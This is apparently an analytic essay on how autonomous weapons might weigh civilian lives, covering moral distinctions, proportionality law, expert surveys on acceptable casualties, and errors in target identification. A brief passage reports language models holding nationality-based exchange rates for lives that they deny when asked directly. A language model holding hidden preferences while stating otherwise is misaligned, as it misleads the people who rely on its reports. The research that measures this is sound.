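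Suppose the eight people at the bridge are all volunteers or all hostages, and the designer gives volunteers no weight. If the weapon estimates a probability *q* that they are volunteers, option B scores 0.8 × (1 − *q*). With an injury counted as a tenth of a death, the smaller charge scores 0.6, so the weapon switches to option B once *q* passes 25%. When *q* is between 25% and 50%, it would therefore run a 10% risk of killing eight people who are more likely to be hostages than volunteers. Giving everyone at the bridge full weight avoids this, but it gives an enemy a reason to put people there.

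### Killing and letting die

A death count doesn't show who caused the deaths. Winter starts from a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track with one man on it or a track with five. Most people think he should steer towards the one. Few people think a surgeon may kill Billy, the healthy passer-by in the transplant case, although the numbers are the same. Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. The surgeon is choosing between killing one person and failing to save five, and the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to help.

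The crossing resembles the surgeon's choice because striking now kills the bystander, while holding fire leaves the fighters to do the killing. A designer who agrees with Foot can multiply the harm the weapon does by a number *m* above 1. With civilian weights only, the bridge scores 0.8*m* and holding fire scores 1.5, so the weapon holds fire once *m* passes 1.875. The harm penalty that Richens and colleagues proposed has the same effect when the default is holding fire, with *m* equal to 1 + *λ*.

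James Rachels gave the best-known argument against the moral distinction between killing and letting die in 1975. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another goes to the bathroom to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first, so Rachels concluded that the difference has no moral importance in itself. The case may not support such a general conclusion, because both men want the boy dead and could spare him without harming anyone. The difference could still matter when saving someone requires killing someone else.

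It is also unclear what counts as letting die when a machine holds fire. If the town removed its guards because the army had promised that the weapon would protect the road, holding fire is closer to withdrawing protection than to failing to offer it. Two weapons with identical sensors and options could need different values of *m* if the army had made such a promise about only one of them.

### Harm as a means and as a side effect

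Many philosophers and most military lawyers also distinguish between harm used as a means to a goal and harm that is a foreseen side effect. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that a hundred people living nearby will die. Another bombs a hundred people in their homes so that the terrified survivors will demand surrender. The same number of people die in each case, with equal certainty. The law may permit the first attack if the factory is important enough, but it always forbids the second. A common explanation is that the second pilot uses people as tools, while the first would be glad if the nearby houses were empty.

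Suppose the weapon in the crossing example could also stop the vehicle by shooting a pedestrian so that her body blocks the road. This would kill one civilian for certain, as striking now does. Both options score 1, so a rule that adds up civilian deaths ranks them equally, even though shooting the pedestrian is a direct attack on a civilian.

A program that plans in steps could detect some of these cases by removing the harm from its prediction and checking whether the plan still worked. If the bystander in option A survived the blast, the strike would still stop the vehicle, so his death is a side effect. If the pedestrian survived and walked away, the road would no longer be blocked, so the plan depends on harming her. The test has a known gap, because the second pilot needs the city only to believe that the hundred people are dead, and a clever programmer could claim that their actual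 deaths were incidental. Philosophers have tried for decades to say how closely a harm must be connected to the means to count as part of the means.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction matters, because the victims die either way and a person's intentions reflect his character rather than determine what he may do. On their view, there is no reason to choose striking now over shooting the pedestrian. But the law does favor striking now, so a weapon that follows the law needs either this test or a separate ban on targeting civilians.

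### The German rules for automated driving

The ninth rule of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) forbids any distinction between people in unavoidable accidents by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. The commission also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

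These last two statements look inconsistent, since a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes steer a car into one person instead of three. The commission answers that the program is chosen before any accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. A program that is set to choose property damage over injury, injury over death, and fewer victims over more could reduce every road user's risk equally, so it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

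The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It followed a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because sacrificing the innocent people on board would treat them as mere instruments. The commission could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save.

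Winter sees the acceptance of counting injuries as the start of a qualified utilitarian approach that could extend to weapons. But Winter objects that the rules avoid choices between lives and return them to the driver, which a weapon often cannot do. The commission did decline to standardise choices between one life and another, but it didn't hand them to the driver. Its rules aim to make abrupt handovers almost unnecessary and require the car to reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency.

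The condition that the program lowers everyone's risk equally is a more serious obstacle. In war it fails for the same reason as Taurek's Coast Guard argument, since people who live beside a likely target already know that they face more of the danger. The ninth rule also forbids those who create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who have no part in them, which is closer to the debate about liability. At the crossing, this would count against killing the bystander. The ban on personal features would also rule out life-year scales, which give an old person's death less weight than a child's, but it would not rule out considering combatant status, which is a role rather than a personal feature.

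### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Programmers usually know about the weights they write. A learned model can contain weights that nobody chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such weights in language models by asking them to choose between two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from different countries being saved from a terminal illness. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, and then fitted a utility to each outcome so that larger differences in utility predicted more consistent choices. For *N* lives from country *X* they fitted the curve

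*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. Two groups of people are equivalent when their utilities are equal, which gives an exchange rate. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly.

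The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to changes in *a* and *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e*^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference in *b*. Halving *d* turns a rate of ten into about 3.2. The logarithm also means that saving two lives instead of one adds as much utility as saving 200 instead of 100, so a program couldn't use the rate as a weight for adding up deaths.

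Wording greatly changes the rates. A critic reran the published code and got about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. When each option also stated that the other group would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The original question may therefore have measured which piece of news the model preferred, rather than whom it would save. The paper's first author replied that the question was meant to compare news, and that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forced choices between two options make answers highly sensitive to framing.

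*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let them reason before answering. The models got the same questions on their own and within tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and in the least similar pair of settings, the rankings of human lives were on average the least consistent. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when it wrote the school essay. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other settings.

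*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the basic method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities fitted to lives of different nationalities predicted about 93% of held-out choices, so the newer models also have consistent rankings. The 93% figure doesn't measure how large the gaps between nationalities are. Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay or translation won a competition. Texts written for outcomes the model ranked high beat texts written for outcomes it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to work hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

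This is good evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives for writing well, but weaker evidence about a model that has to choose between people, where the ranking is directly relevant to the answer. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports that Hatemo and colleagues found nationality to be the strongest influence on tram-style decisions in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, ahead of age and gender, though even those decisions were answers to written questions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty predict their actions substantially better than the preferences they state.

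All these experiments tested preferences that language models express in text, not weapons, so they don't show that any weapon weights lives by nationality. They matter to a designer who wants a learned model to score harm, as some of the proposed algorithms allow. As a precaution, the designer could give the model two strike reports that differ only in the victims' nationality and compare the scores. Because the setting affects the answers so much, the test should use reports in the form the weapon would process.

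## Weighing civilian harm against military gain

Weights for different people's lives help a weapon rank attacks by harm, but they don't show whether any attack is worth making. If a weapon's rule counts the harm the weapon itself does but not what an attack achieves, the weapon will hold fire whenever civilians are at risk. The law of war requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, but contains no scale for doing so.

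### The treaty wording

Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what was expected before the attack. A commander who had good reason to expect no civilian deaths has not broken the rule if a family turns out to be sheltering in the cellar. An attack expected to kill fifty civilians can still be unlawful even if nobody dies because everyone happened to be at the market.

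The wording of the proportionality rule is a compromise. Sari describes in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* how negotiators disagreed over it in the 1970s. Several governments wanted no rule, because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Others found the draft too vague. A third group replied that a total ban on incidental harm was unrealistic where troops and civilians are mixed, and that some limit was better than none. The negotiators agreed on the rule once they had tied it to the duty of precautions.

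The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which the philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) quotes, defines advantage fairly narrowly, as ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened. Whether political gains count is less clear. Winter cites a claims commission that accepted an Ethiopian attack on a power station partly because the attack pressured Eritrea to agree to a ceasefire. If such pressure counts, almost anything that hurts the enemy's country might count too.

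### One attack or the whole operation

States disagree about how much of the fighting to count when assessing the advantage of an attack under the Protocol. According to Winter, Britain has declared that the advantage is that of the attack "considered as a whole", not of isolated parts of it. Canada goes further and looks at the success of the overall operation. Ten other states, including the United States, France and Germany, have taken a similarly broad view. The statute of the International Criminal Court also refers to "overall" advantage, although the ICRC insisted during the drafting that this word did not change the ordinary rule.

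Some broad reading of military advantage is hard to avoid. Suppose an army has to destroy five bridges to stop an enemy advance, and destroying only four would achieve nothing. Each strike on its own brings almost no advantage, so a strictly narrow reading would forbid killing even one civilian at any of the bridges.

The broad reading can also permit too many civilian deaths. Suppose stopping the advance would justify at most 20 civilian deaths, and each of the five strikes would kill eight civilians. If the commander compares each strike's eight deaths with the advantage of the whole operation, every strike passes, yet together they kill 40 people. Harm and advantage have to be measured across the same set of strikes, and Winter accepts the broad reading on roughly this condition. A weapon that deals with one target at a time cannot meet the condition unless somebody gives it the total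 harm and advantage for the whole set.

Officials sometimes extend the comparison to a whole war. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) quotes an Israeli military spokesman who in December 2023 called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". He may have been referring to self-defence under the UN Charter, which has a separate proportionality test. Such a ratio is nearly useless as evidence about particular attacks, because it leaves out what each attack achieved and averages careful strikes with reckless ones.

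Average civilian deaths per sortie can mislead, because a few incidents may cause most of the deaths. NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia killed about 500 civilians in 10,484 strike sorties, or one death for every 21 sorties. But Human Rights Watch found that 12 of the 90 incidents it documented accounted for nearly two thirds of the deaths.

### Unlike quantities

Those figures appear in a review of the bombing by a committee for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The committee found no incident that called for a criminal investigation, but it acknowledged that the test is difficult to apply, writing that the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". It gave two easy cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is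 ploughing nearby.

For harder cases the committee listed questions that remain unresolved:

- What relative values should commanders give to military advantage and to civilian harm?
- What belongs in each total?
- Over what period and area should they measure?
- How much danger must they accept for their own forces to spare civilians?

The 2000 report to the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to weigh military advantage and civilian harm the same way, and that commanders from different armies would probably not always agree either. It used the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as its standard, and said that such commanders would agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

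Lives and military advantage are often called incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure both. People can still compare them in clear cases, as the committee did with the socks and the farmer, but the lack of a unit matters in harder cases. Suppose an officer can't tell whether ten deaths would be excessive for destroying a certain radar station. If ten deaths exactly balanced the gain, sparing one person would settle the question, but most officers would be just as unsure about nine. Similarly, Zając thinks we would doubt the sanity of someone who would make seven families homeless to save a life, but not eight.

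A program must switch from attacking to holding fire at some numerical threshold. Sorting harm and advantage into grades doesn't remove this problem. J. D. Wright proposed grading each as marginal, moderate or substantial, but Zając points out that people would then argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive".

*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* and the think tank HCSS both warn that relying too much on computed models may displace human judgement. The paper adds that this may make civilian harm seem normal. The risk is serious, but unaided judgement is also flawed. Zając cites evidence that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans and to value their troops' lives above those of enemy civilians. A vague rule allows both biases to affect the decision.

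### Winter's proposal

Winter thinks a machine can do the weighing if people prepare it properly. His argument has four steps:

1. Proportionality is already a utilitarian principle, because it weighs gain against harm as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham weighed pleasure against pain.
2. Military advantage can be restated as lives saved and injuries prevented, which puts both sides in the same unit.
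3. Bentham's seven "dimensions" of pleasure and pain show what to measure.
4. People set the values before anyone deploys the weapon, so the machine only does arithmetic.

The first step overstates how closely the legal test resembles utilitarianism. A utilitarian counts everyone's suffering, including that of enemy fighters, which the legal test leaves out. Winter also describes the rule as requiring military gain to outweigh civilian harm, but the treaty forbids only excessive harm. Zając quotes a legal scholar who holds that an attack breaks the rule only if the harm significantly and unreasonably outweighs the advantage.

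Some critics want a stricter test. In a comment published with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), the Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer proposes allowing an attack only if its military advantage is significantly greater than the harm to civilians. He considers this stricter and clearer than "not excessive". The legal philosopher Adil Haque would forbid any attack that is not clearly proportionate.

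The crossing example shows how much these tests differ. Stopping the vehicle saves an expected 1.5 townspeople, so we set the gain at 1.5. We count a permanent injury as a tenth of a death and, for illustration only, take "significantly" and "excessive" both to mean a factor of two.

| Attack | Harm | Gain exceeds harm | Gain is at least twice the harm | Harm is at most twice the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
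| A: strike now | 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A, with two bystanders | 2 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| B: strike at the bridge | 0.8 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| C: smaller charge | 0.6 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last column is closest to the treaty. A weapon programmed with Winter's version would therefore not carry out some lawful attacks. Winter might welcome this, since he hopes states will give civilian harm extra weight.

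The second step means that the 1.5 lives gained by stopping the vehicle are the same 1.5 lives that would be lost by holding fire. When military advantage consists only of lives saved, gain exceeds harm exactly when attacking would lose fewer lives than holding fire. Weighing the two then adds nothing to a least-harm rule that counts the results of not firing, and it raises all the same disputes about killing, letting die and whose lives count.

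In some cases, lives saved are a natural measure of military gain. Zając discusses an American captain, described by the lawyer Gary Solis, who was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to get the occupants out of a building, the captain fired missiles into it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. The missiles killed them and probably some Taliban fighters. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, the strike saved two soldiers and killed two civilians. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would accept that outcome, because he holds that a nation should give its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equal weight. On Zając's reading, Hurka's view would have forbidden the strike if the building had held two mothers with two children each.

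The military value of most targets is harder to convert into lives saved. Suppose a strike on a headquarters has a 1% chance of shortening a war by ten days, and the war kills 200 people a day. The strike then saves 20 lives on average, but only two if the chance is 0.1%. No staff officer could reliably tell these probabilities apart, yet they change the permitted number of civilian deaths tenfold. Kremnitzer also recommends restating advantage as lives saved on both sides where possible, though he admits that the estimates are difficult. As another check, he suggests asking how many of our own civilians' deaths we would consider justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage.

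Bentham's dimensions are intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance of more of the same), purity (the chance of not being followed by the opposite) and extent, the number of people affected. Intensity and duration correspond to an injury's weight and the years someone lives with it. Multiplying these by certainty and adding over everyone affected gives expected harm, which the proposed algorithms already use. Fecundity and purity are useful reminders to count later effects, such as deaths after a power cut, but a program that already predicts those deaths would count them twice if it also scored fecundity and purity. Nearness is harder to justify, because a child who dies of cholera next month has lost as much as one who dies today, and certainty already covers the difficulty of forecasting her death.

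So the list adds little to the formula and contains no values. Winter notes that Bentham did not expect anyone to apply the method with mathematical precision to every judgement.

Winter argues that the last step would replace one person's subjective judgement with something more objective. It would also make the weapon more consistent. But a committee could fix only some of the numbers in advance, such as the weight of a lost arm, which can stay the same for years. It could not do this for the military value of a hill, which can go from vital to worthless within days.

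### Zając's three solutions

Zając agrees that machines cannot judge whether harm is excessive, and asks when people can do it for them in advance. He divides a proportionality judgement into three parts: estimating collateral damage, assessing the advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. The first is mostly physics, and software already helps with it. People have to do the other two, though sometimes they can do so hours or days before the strike. This leads to three ways of using autonomous weapons, which can be combined:

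1. Send them only where there are no civilians. Zając thinks this covers almost all air combat, most naval combat, and some deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones.
2. Send them against particular targets that commanders have already assessed. The commander sets the most collateral damage that the target justifies, and the weapon attacks only if its own estimate stays within that limit.
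3. Give each class of target a "price tag". Every few days, commanders decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying, say, a tank in a certain sector, and the weapon looks for tanks there.

Advance judgements of a target's military value can go out of date. Zając thinks a rail link will probably be as important tomorrow as today, but a building may stop being key to the enemy's defences within an hour. He accepts that a weapon out of contact might then make a disproportionate strike, and compares the weapon to a pilot or submarine crew who cannot receive new orders.

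The price tags have attracted the most criticism. Marcus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Zając replies that this value can be determined an hour before a strike, though not before a war, since otherwise nobody could lawfully fire a torpedo, which also takes time to arrive. Daniele Amoroso objects that price tags trivialise the judgement by making it merely quantitative. Zając answers that hospitals use formulas for triage, and that few people would have wanted each local doctor to distribute COVID vaccines by intuition. The comparison supports planning ahead, but triage rules decide who gets help first rather than whether a killing is permitted.

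Zając also argues that price tags would make weapons cautious, because destroying a working tank nearly always weakens the enemy somewhat, and the weapon would ignore any further advantage that a particular tank's position might add. But the weapons would be cautious only if the staff set the tag by the least valuable tank in the sector, since a tag based on the average would be too high for many tanks. The tag should also account for abandoned tanks, which Zając expects weapons to often mistake for working ones. If one detected tank in five is abandoned and destroying it gains nothing, a tag of five civilian deaths should fall to four.

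A tag must also specify whether it limits expected or possible deaths. At the crossing, a tag of one death allows striking now. It allows the bridge strike only if it limits expected deaths, because that strike has 0.8 expected deaths but eight possible deaths.

Louise Doswald-Beck objected that it is impossible to say how many civilians a factory is worth. Zając replies that reasonable people would nearly always call 100 deaths excessive for a tank, and would usually not call one death excessive. He is probably right, but a tag has to be a single number, and his reply doesn't settle which number between 1 and 100 to use.

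### Asking experts for a number

In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether experts agree on such numbers. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

Each participant read about two possible attacks in the same invented war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, and after two weeks both sides have lost many soldiers and civilians. In one scenario, A can destroy B's main headquarters, which would seriously damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can destroy a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses. Both targets are close to crowded areas, A cannot gain the same advantage with less harm, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow.

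Participants first judged whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. Across the two targets, about 90% of the academics, 96% of the officers and 72% of the public thought so. Those who did could then answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, at almost any cost in civilian lives, or up to a number of deaths that they named. They could also decline to give a reasoned answer. These are the results for the people who named a number:

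| Target | Group | People who named a number | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 66 | 50 | 125 | 500 | 2,027 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 99 | 30 | 50 | 200 | 11,448 |
| Headquarters | Public | 196 | 10 | 47.5 | 100 | 53,393 |
| Air base | Academics | 69 | 15 | 50 | 100 | 527 |
| Air base | Officers | 99 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 30,888 |
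| Air base | Public | 160 | 12 | 40 | 100 | 90,259 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics set the limit at 50 deaths or fewer, and another quarter at 500 or more. The means are so high because a few people gave very large numbers.

As a practical test of agreement, Statman and colleagues required the gap between the quartiles to be no larger than the median. For academics judging the headquarters, it was 3.6 times the median. When the experts were divided by nationality, still no group met the test. Non-American academics judging the headquarters came closest, with a ratio of 1.15, and American officers judging the same target were furthest away, with 5.43. Academic field and combat experience made no real difference.

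The American experts accepted more civilian deaths than the other experts did, and they also disagreed more with one another. The researchers suggest that the two patterns are connected, because people find it harder to tell large numbers apart. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* emphasises that Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

The experts did better on sensitivity, meaning whether they would accept more deaths for the more valuable target. On average, academics and officers set a higher limit for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public showed no significant difference. These results average the ratios of each person's two answers, which a few large ratios can distort, but a separate regression found the same pattern. Experts seem to know that the limit should rise with the target's value, but not what it should be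 for a given target. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, also found that the judgements of 331 legal experts on targeted killings responded to relevant facts.

To test for bias, the researchers varied three details that should not matter: the order of the scenarios, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned a figure of 30 deaths. At least one of these details influenced the academics and the public. The researchers found no such effect among the officers, but they could have missed a modest one because so few officers gave numbers.

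The study is good evidence that experts lack a shared number, but it doesn't show exactly why. Only 66 of the 289 academics gave a number for the headquarters. Some of the others may have believed that no number could be right, which would fit the view that lives and advantage are incommensurable. Kremnitzer adds that participants may have imagined different amounts of military advantage. They were given no estimate of how many lives each attack would save, and were told that nobody could predict this with certainty. So two people could agree completely on how to weigh lives and still name different limits. The experiment therefore doesn't test Winter's proposal directly. To do that, researchers would have to tell participants how many lives an attack would save and see whether their answers came closer together.

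### Training a machine on these answers

Suppose a developer trained a model on the academics' answers to set a weapon's limit for the headquarters. If the training penalises the square of each error, as is common, the best single prediction is the mean, 2,027 deaths. If it penalises the absolute size of each error, the best prediction is the median, 125. For the officers, the mean is 11,448 and the median is 50. Any sensible developer would discard the extreme answers, but would then be deciding whose moral judgement to ignore. The limit would also change depending on whether the annotators were academics or officers, or Americans or Israelis.

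A more careful design would account for the disagreement among respondents. The model could predict the lower quartile of their answers, 50 deaths for the academics and 30 for the officers, and refer any attack expected to cause more deaths to a person. Even then, people who refused to name a number would not affect the limit.

When reviewing an attack, investigators are required by law to consider only what the commander could have known at the time, but annotators who learn how many people died may judge the decision by its result. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, designed an experiment on such biases with laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. A developer can reduce the risk by hiding the outcome from annotators.

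Language models are trained on many people's opinions about war, but most tests of them concern easier questions than proportionality. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested whether eight models refused requests that plainly violated the law of war, which a model can do without weighing civilian harm against military gain. Most of the models refused, although their explanations varied in clarity and consistency.

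*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* comes closer to testing proportionality. It ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since superseded, through 90 simulated conflicts and recorded the average and highest civilian casualties each model accepted. Those figures measure tolerance for harm, but accepting 20 deaths to destroy a headquarters is very different from accepting 20 to destroy a lorry. A test of proportionality would hold the casualties fixed while changing the military advantage, then do the reverse. It could show whether a model responds to both, as the experts did, but not whether the model's limit is correct, because the experts did not agree on an answer to compare it with.

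Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that armed forces already use AI systems to support targeting decisions without transparent testing. It also reports that the United States credits these systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, one officer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds to weigh each target.

### Judging the commander instead

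De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), three of the researchers behind the experiment, argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest assessing proportionality with virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. One could then ask whether a commander was honest about the likely deaths and took them seriously, without first agreeing on a number. A weapon has no character to assess, so the question would have to be about the people who built and deployed it.

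The legal scholar Amichai Cohen, in another comment on the experiment, emphasizes procedure. He describes a view that the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose and meant to protect civilians mainly through the steps a commander must take: gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, giving warnings where possible and investigating deaths afterwards. According to Cohen, the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks all involved a failure to take precautions, and no court has convicted anyone only for causing too many deaths. Designers could build many of these steps into a weapon's procedures, but two conscientious commanders could follow every step and still set their limits at 50 and 500.

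Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that states might hold back in doubtful cases when a conflict does not threaten their existence, and otherwise use their best judgement. They acknowledge that holding back also has a moral drawback, because it can leave an aggressor free to continue. A programmer could easily implement both settings, but a government at war would choose which one to use. According to JURIST, Israeli officials have already argued that the law permits higher civilian casualties when the state's survival is at stake.

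## Predicting harm in combat

Experts disagree about how many civilian deaths would be excessive, and would still disagree if they knew exactly how many people an attack would kill. The weapon at the crossing has had exact figures so far, but nobody has them in combat. A real weapon would have to estimate them, so a least-harm rule could only select the option with the lowest estimated harm.

The estimate can be wrong about who the target is, who is nearby, what the weapon will do and what will happen afterwards. Such errors matter legally even before anyone fires. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, conclude that using an autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be sufficiently foreseen would most likely be unlawful.

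### Who the target is

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that in about half of the incidents in which American forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, the forces had mistaken civilians for a military target. The forces used to assume that the civilians they killed had been close to a genuine target. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in several wars, using military records and, where available, information from the press and civil society groups.

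CNA (2018) gives examples of misidentification that a more accurate missile would not prevent. In an area with daily attacks on coalition troops, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Sometimes a drone crew correctly identifies a fighter's vehicle, but loses it among others and follows a civilian one by mistake.

CNA studied incidents in which civilians came to harm, so "half" is a share of those incidents, not of all identifications. The figure could be that high even if soldiers identified nearly every target correctly.

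A classifier can also be right most of the time and wrong about most of the vehicles it selects. Suppose 1% of the vehicles in an area are hostile, and the weapon's classifier is right 95% of the time about hostile and civilian vehicles alike. Out of 10,000 vehicles:

| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

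Only 95 of the 590 flagged vehicles, about 16%, are hostile. There are so many civilian vehicles that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces about five times as many false flags as correct ones.

A harm score that counts only bystanders leaves out the people inside the other 84%. Suppose the vehicle at the crossing carries two people whether or not it is hostile, civilians in it would pose no danger to the town, and the smaller charge would not hurt the occupants. As before, a permanent injury counts as a fraction *w* of a death.

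| Option | Expected civilian harm if the vehicle is certainly hostile | Expected civilian harm if the chance is 16% |
|---|---|---|
| A: strike now | 1 | 2.68 |
| B: strike at the bridge | 0.8 | 2.48 |
| C: smaller charge | 6*w* | 6*w* |
| D: hold fire | 1.5 | 0.24 |

Holding fire now does far less harm than either lethal strike, and the smaller charge does less harm than holding fire only if *w* is below 0.04. The bridge option does less harm than holding fire only if the chance that the vehicle is hostile exceeds 80%. If 1% of traffic is hostile, a classifier would have to be correct about 99.75% of the time to reach that level.

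If the classifier examined each flagged vehicle again and its errors were independent, the chance that a vehicle flagged twice was hostile would rise to about 78%, just short of the threshold. Commanders can also raise this chance by using the weapon where more of the vehicles are hostile. On a road where 18% are hostile, the 95% classifier meets the threshold with a single look.

Errors are often correlated, though. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to a different vantage point and saw that the two were children. Another look from the original position might have produced the same mistake.

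The coalition fighting Islamic State (IS) made this kind of error in September 2015, when it bombed the home of an Iraqi man, Basim Razzo, and his brother's house next door, believing the houses were an IS headquarters. Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew died. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal call this a best case for the coalition, which had weeks to plan and had filmed the houses with drones. Khan had asked officers whether they allowed for the fact that many women living under IS did not leave their homes. If the officers did not allow for this, more hours of film showing no women would have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

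### Who is nearby, and what the weapon does

An attacker can misidentify a target, fail to see people near it, or make both errors at once. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the military had mistaken an aid worker for an IS fighter and had not seen children who were outside the frame of the drone's video.

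Lewis and Ilachinski found that people moving into the target area unseen were a leading cause of civilian harm in recent American operations. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, so they see less of the surroundings. Other victims were already there, inside buildings or vehicles. Investigators have confirmed cases of families who hid indoors during heavy fighting and died there, though planners may assume that civilians flee.

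The weapon can also miss, or hit its target and damage the house next door. If the target contains fuel or ammunition, a secondary explosion can reach people far outside the weapon's blast radius. A program that estimated harm from the warhead's size alone would not count them.

The consequences after a strike are even harder to predict. In Afghanistan, some second strikes hit people who had come to help the victims of the first. CNA attributed these deaths to inadequate estimates before the second strike, although news reports had suggested that the helpers were deliberately targeted. Lewis and Ilachinski add that armed forces often ignore the effects of damage to electricity and water supplies.

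Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few had harmed civilians. CNA found that the change increased harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways of warning drivers before treating them as a threat. A program that scored only the direct danger from each shot would have recommended the same change.

### Collateral damage estimation

Armed forces already predict some of this harm with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The American version appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and later revisions. Staff keep lists of places that should not be attacked, estimate what different weapons would do to people and buildings around a target, and look for ways to reduce the damage. Analysts qualify through a five-day course, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026).

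By design, the estimate concerns people other than the target. If the supposed fighters are farmers, their deaths are not in it. Lewis and Ilachinski list further gaps:

- The estimate describes one moment, and no standard tool checks whether anything has changed by the time of the attack.
- It relies on a standard statistical model of where civilians are, though war disrupts their routines.
- Nobody corrects the models by comparing their predictions with the results of actual strikes.

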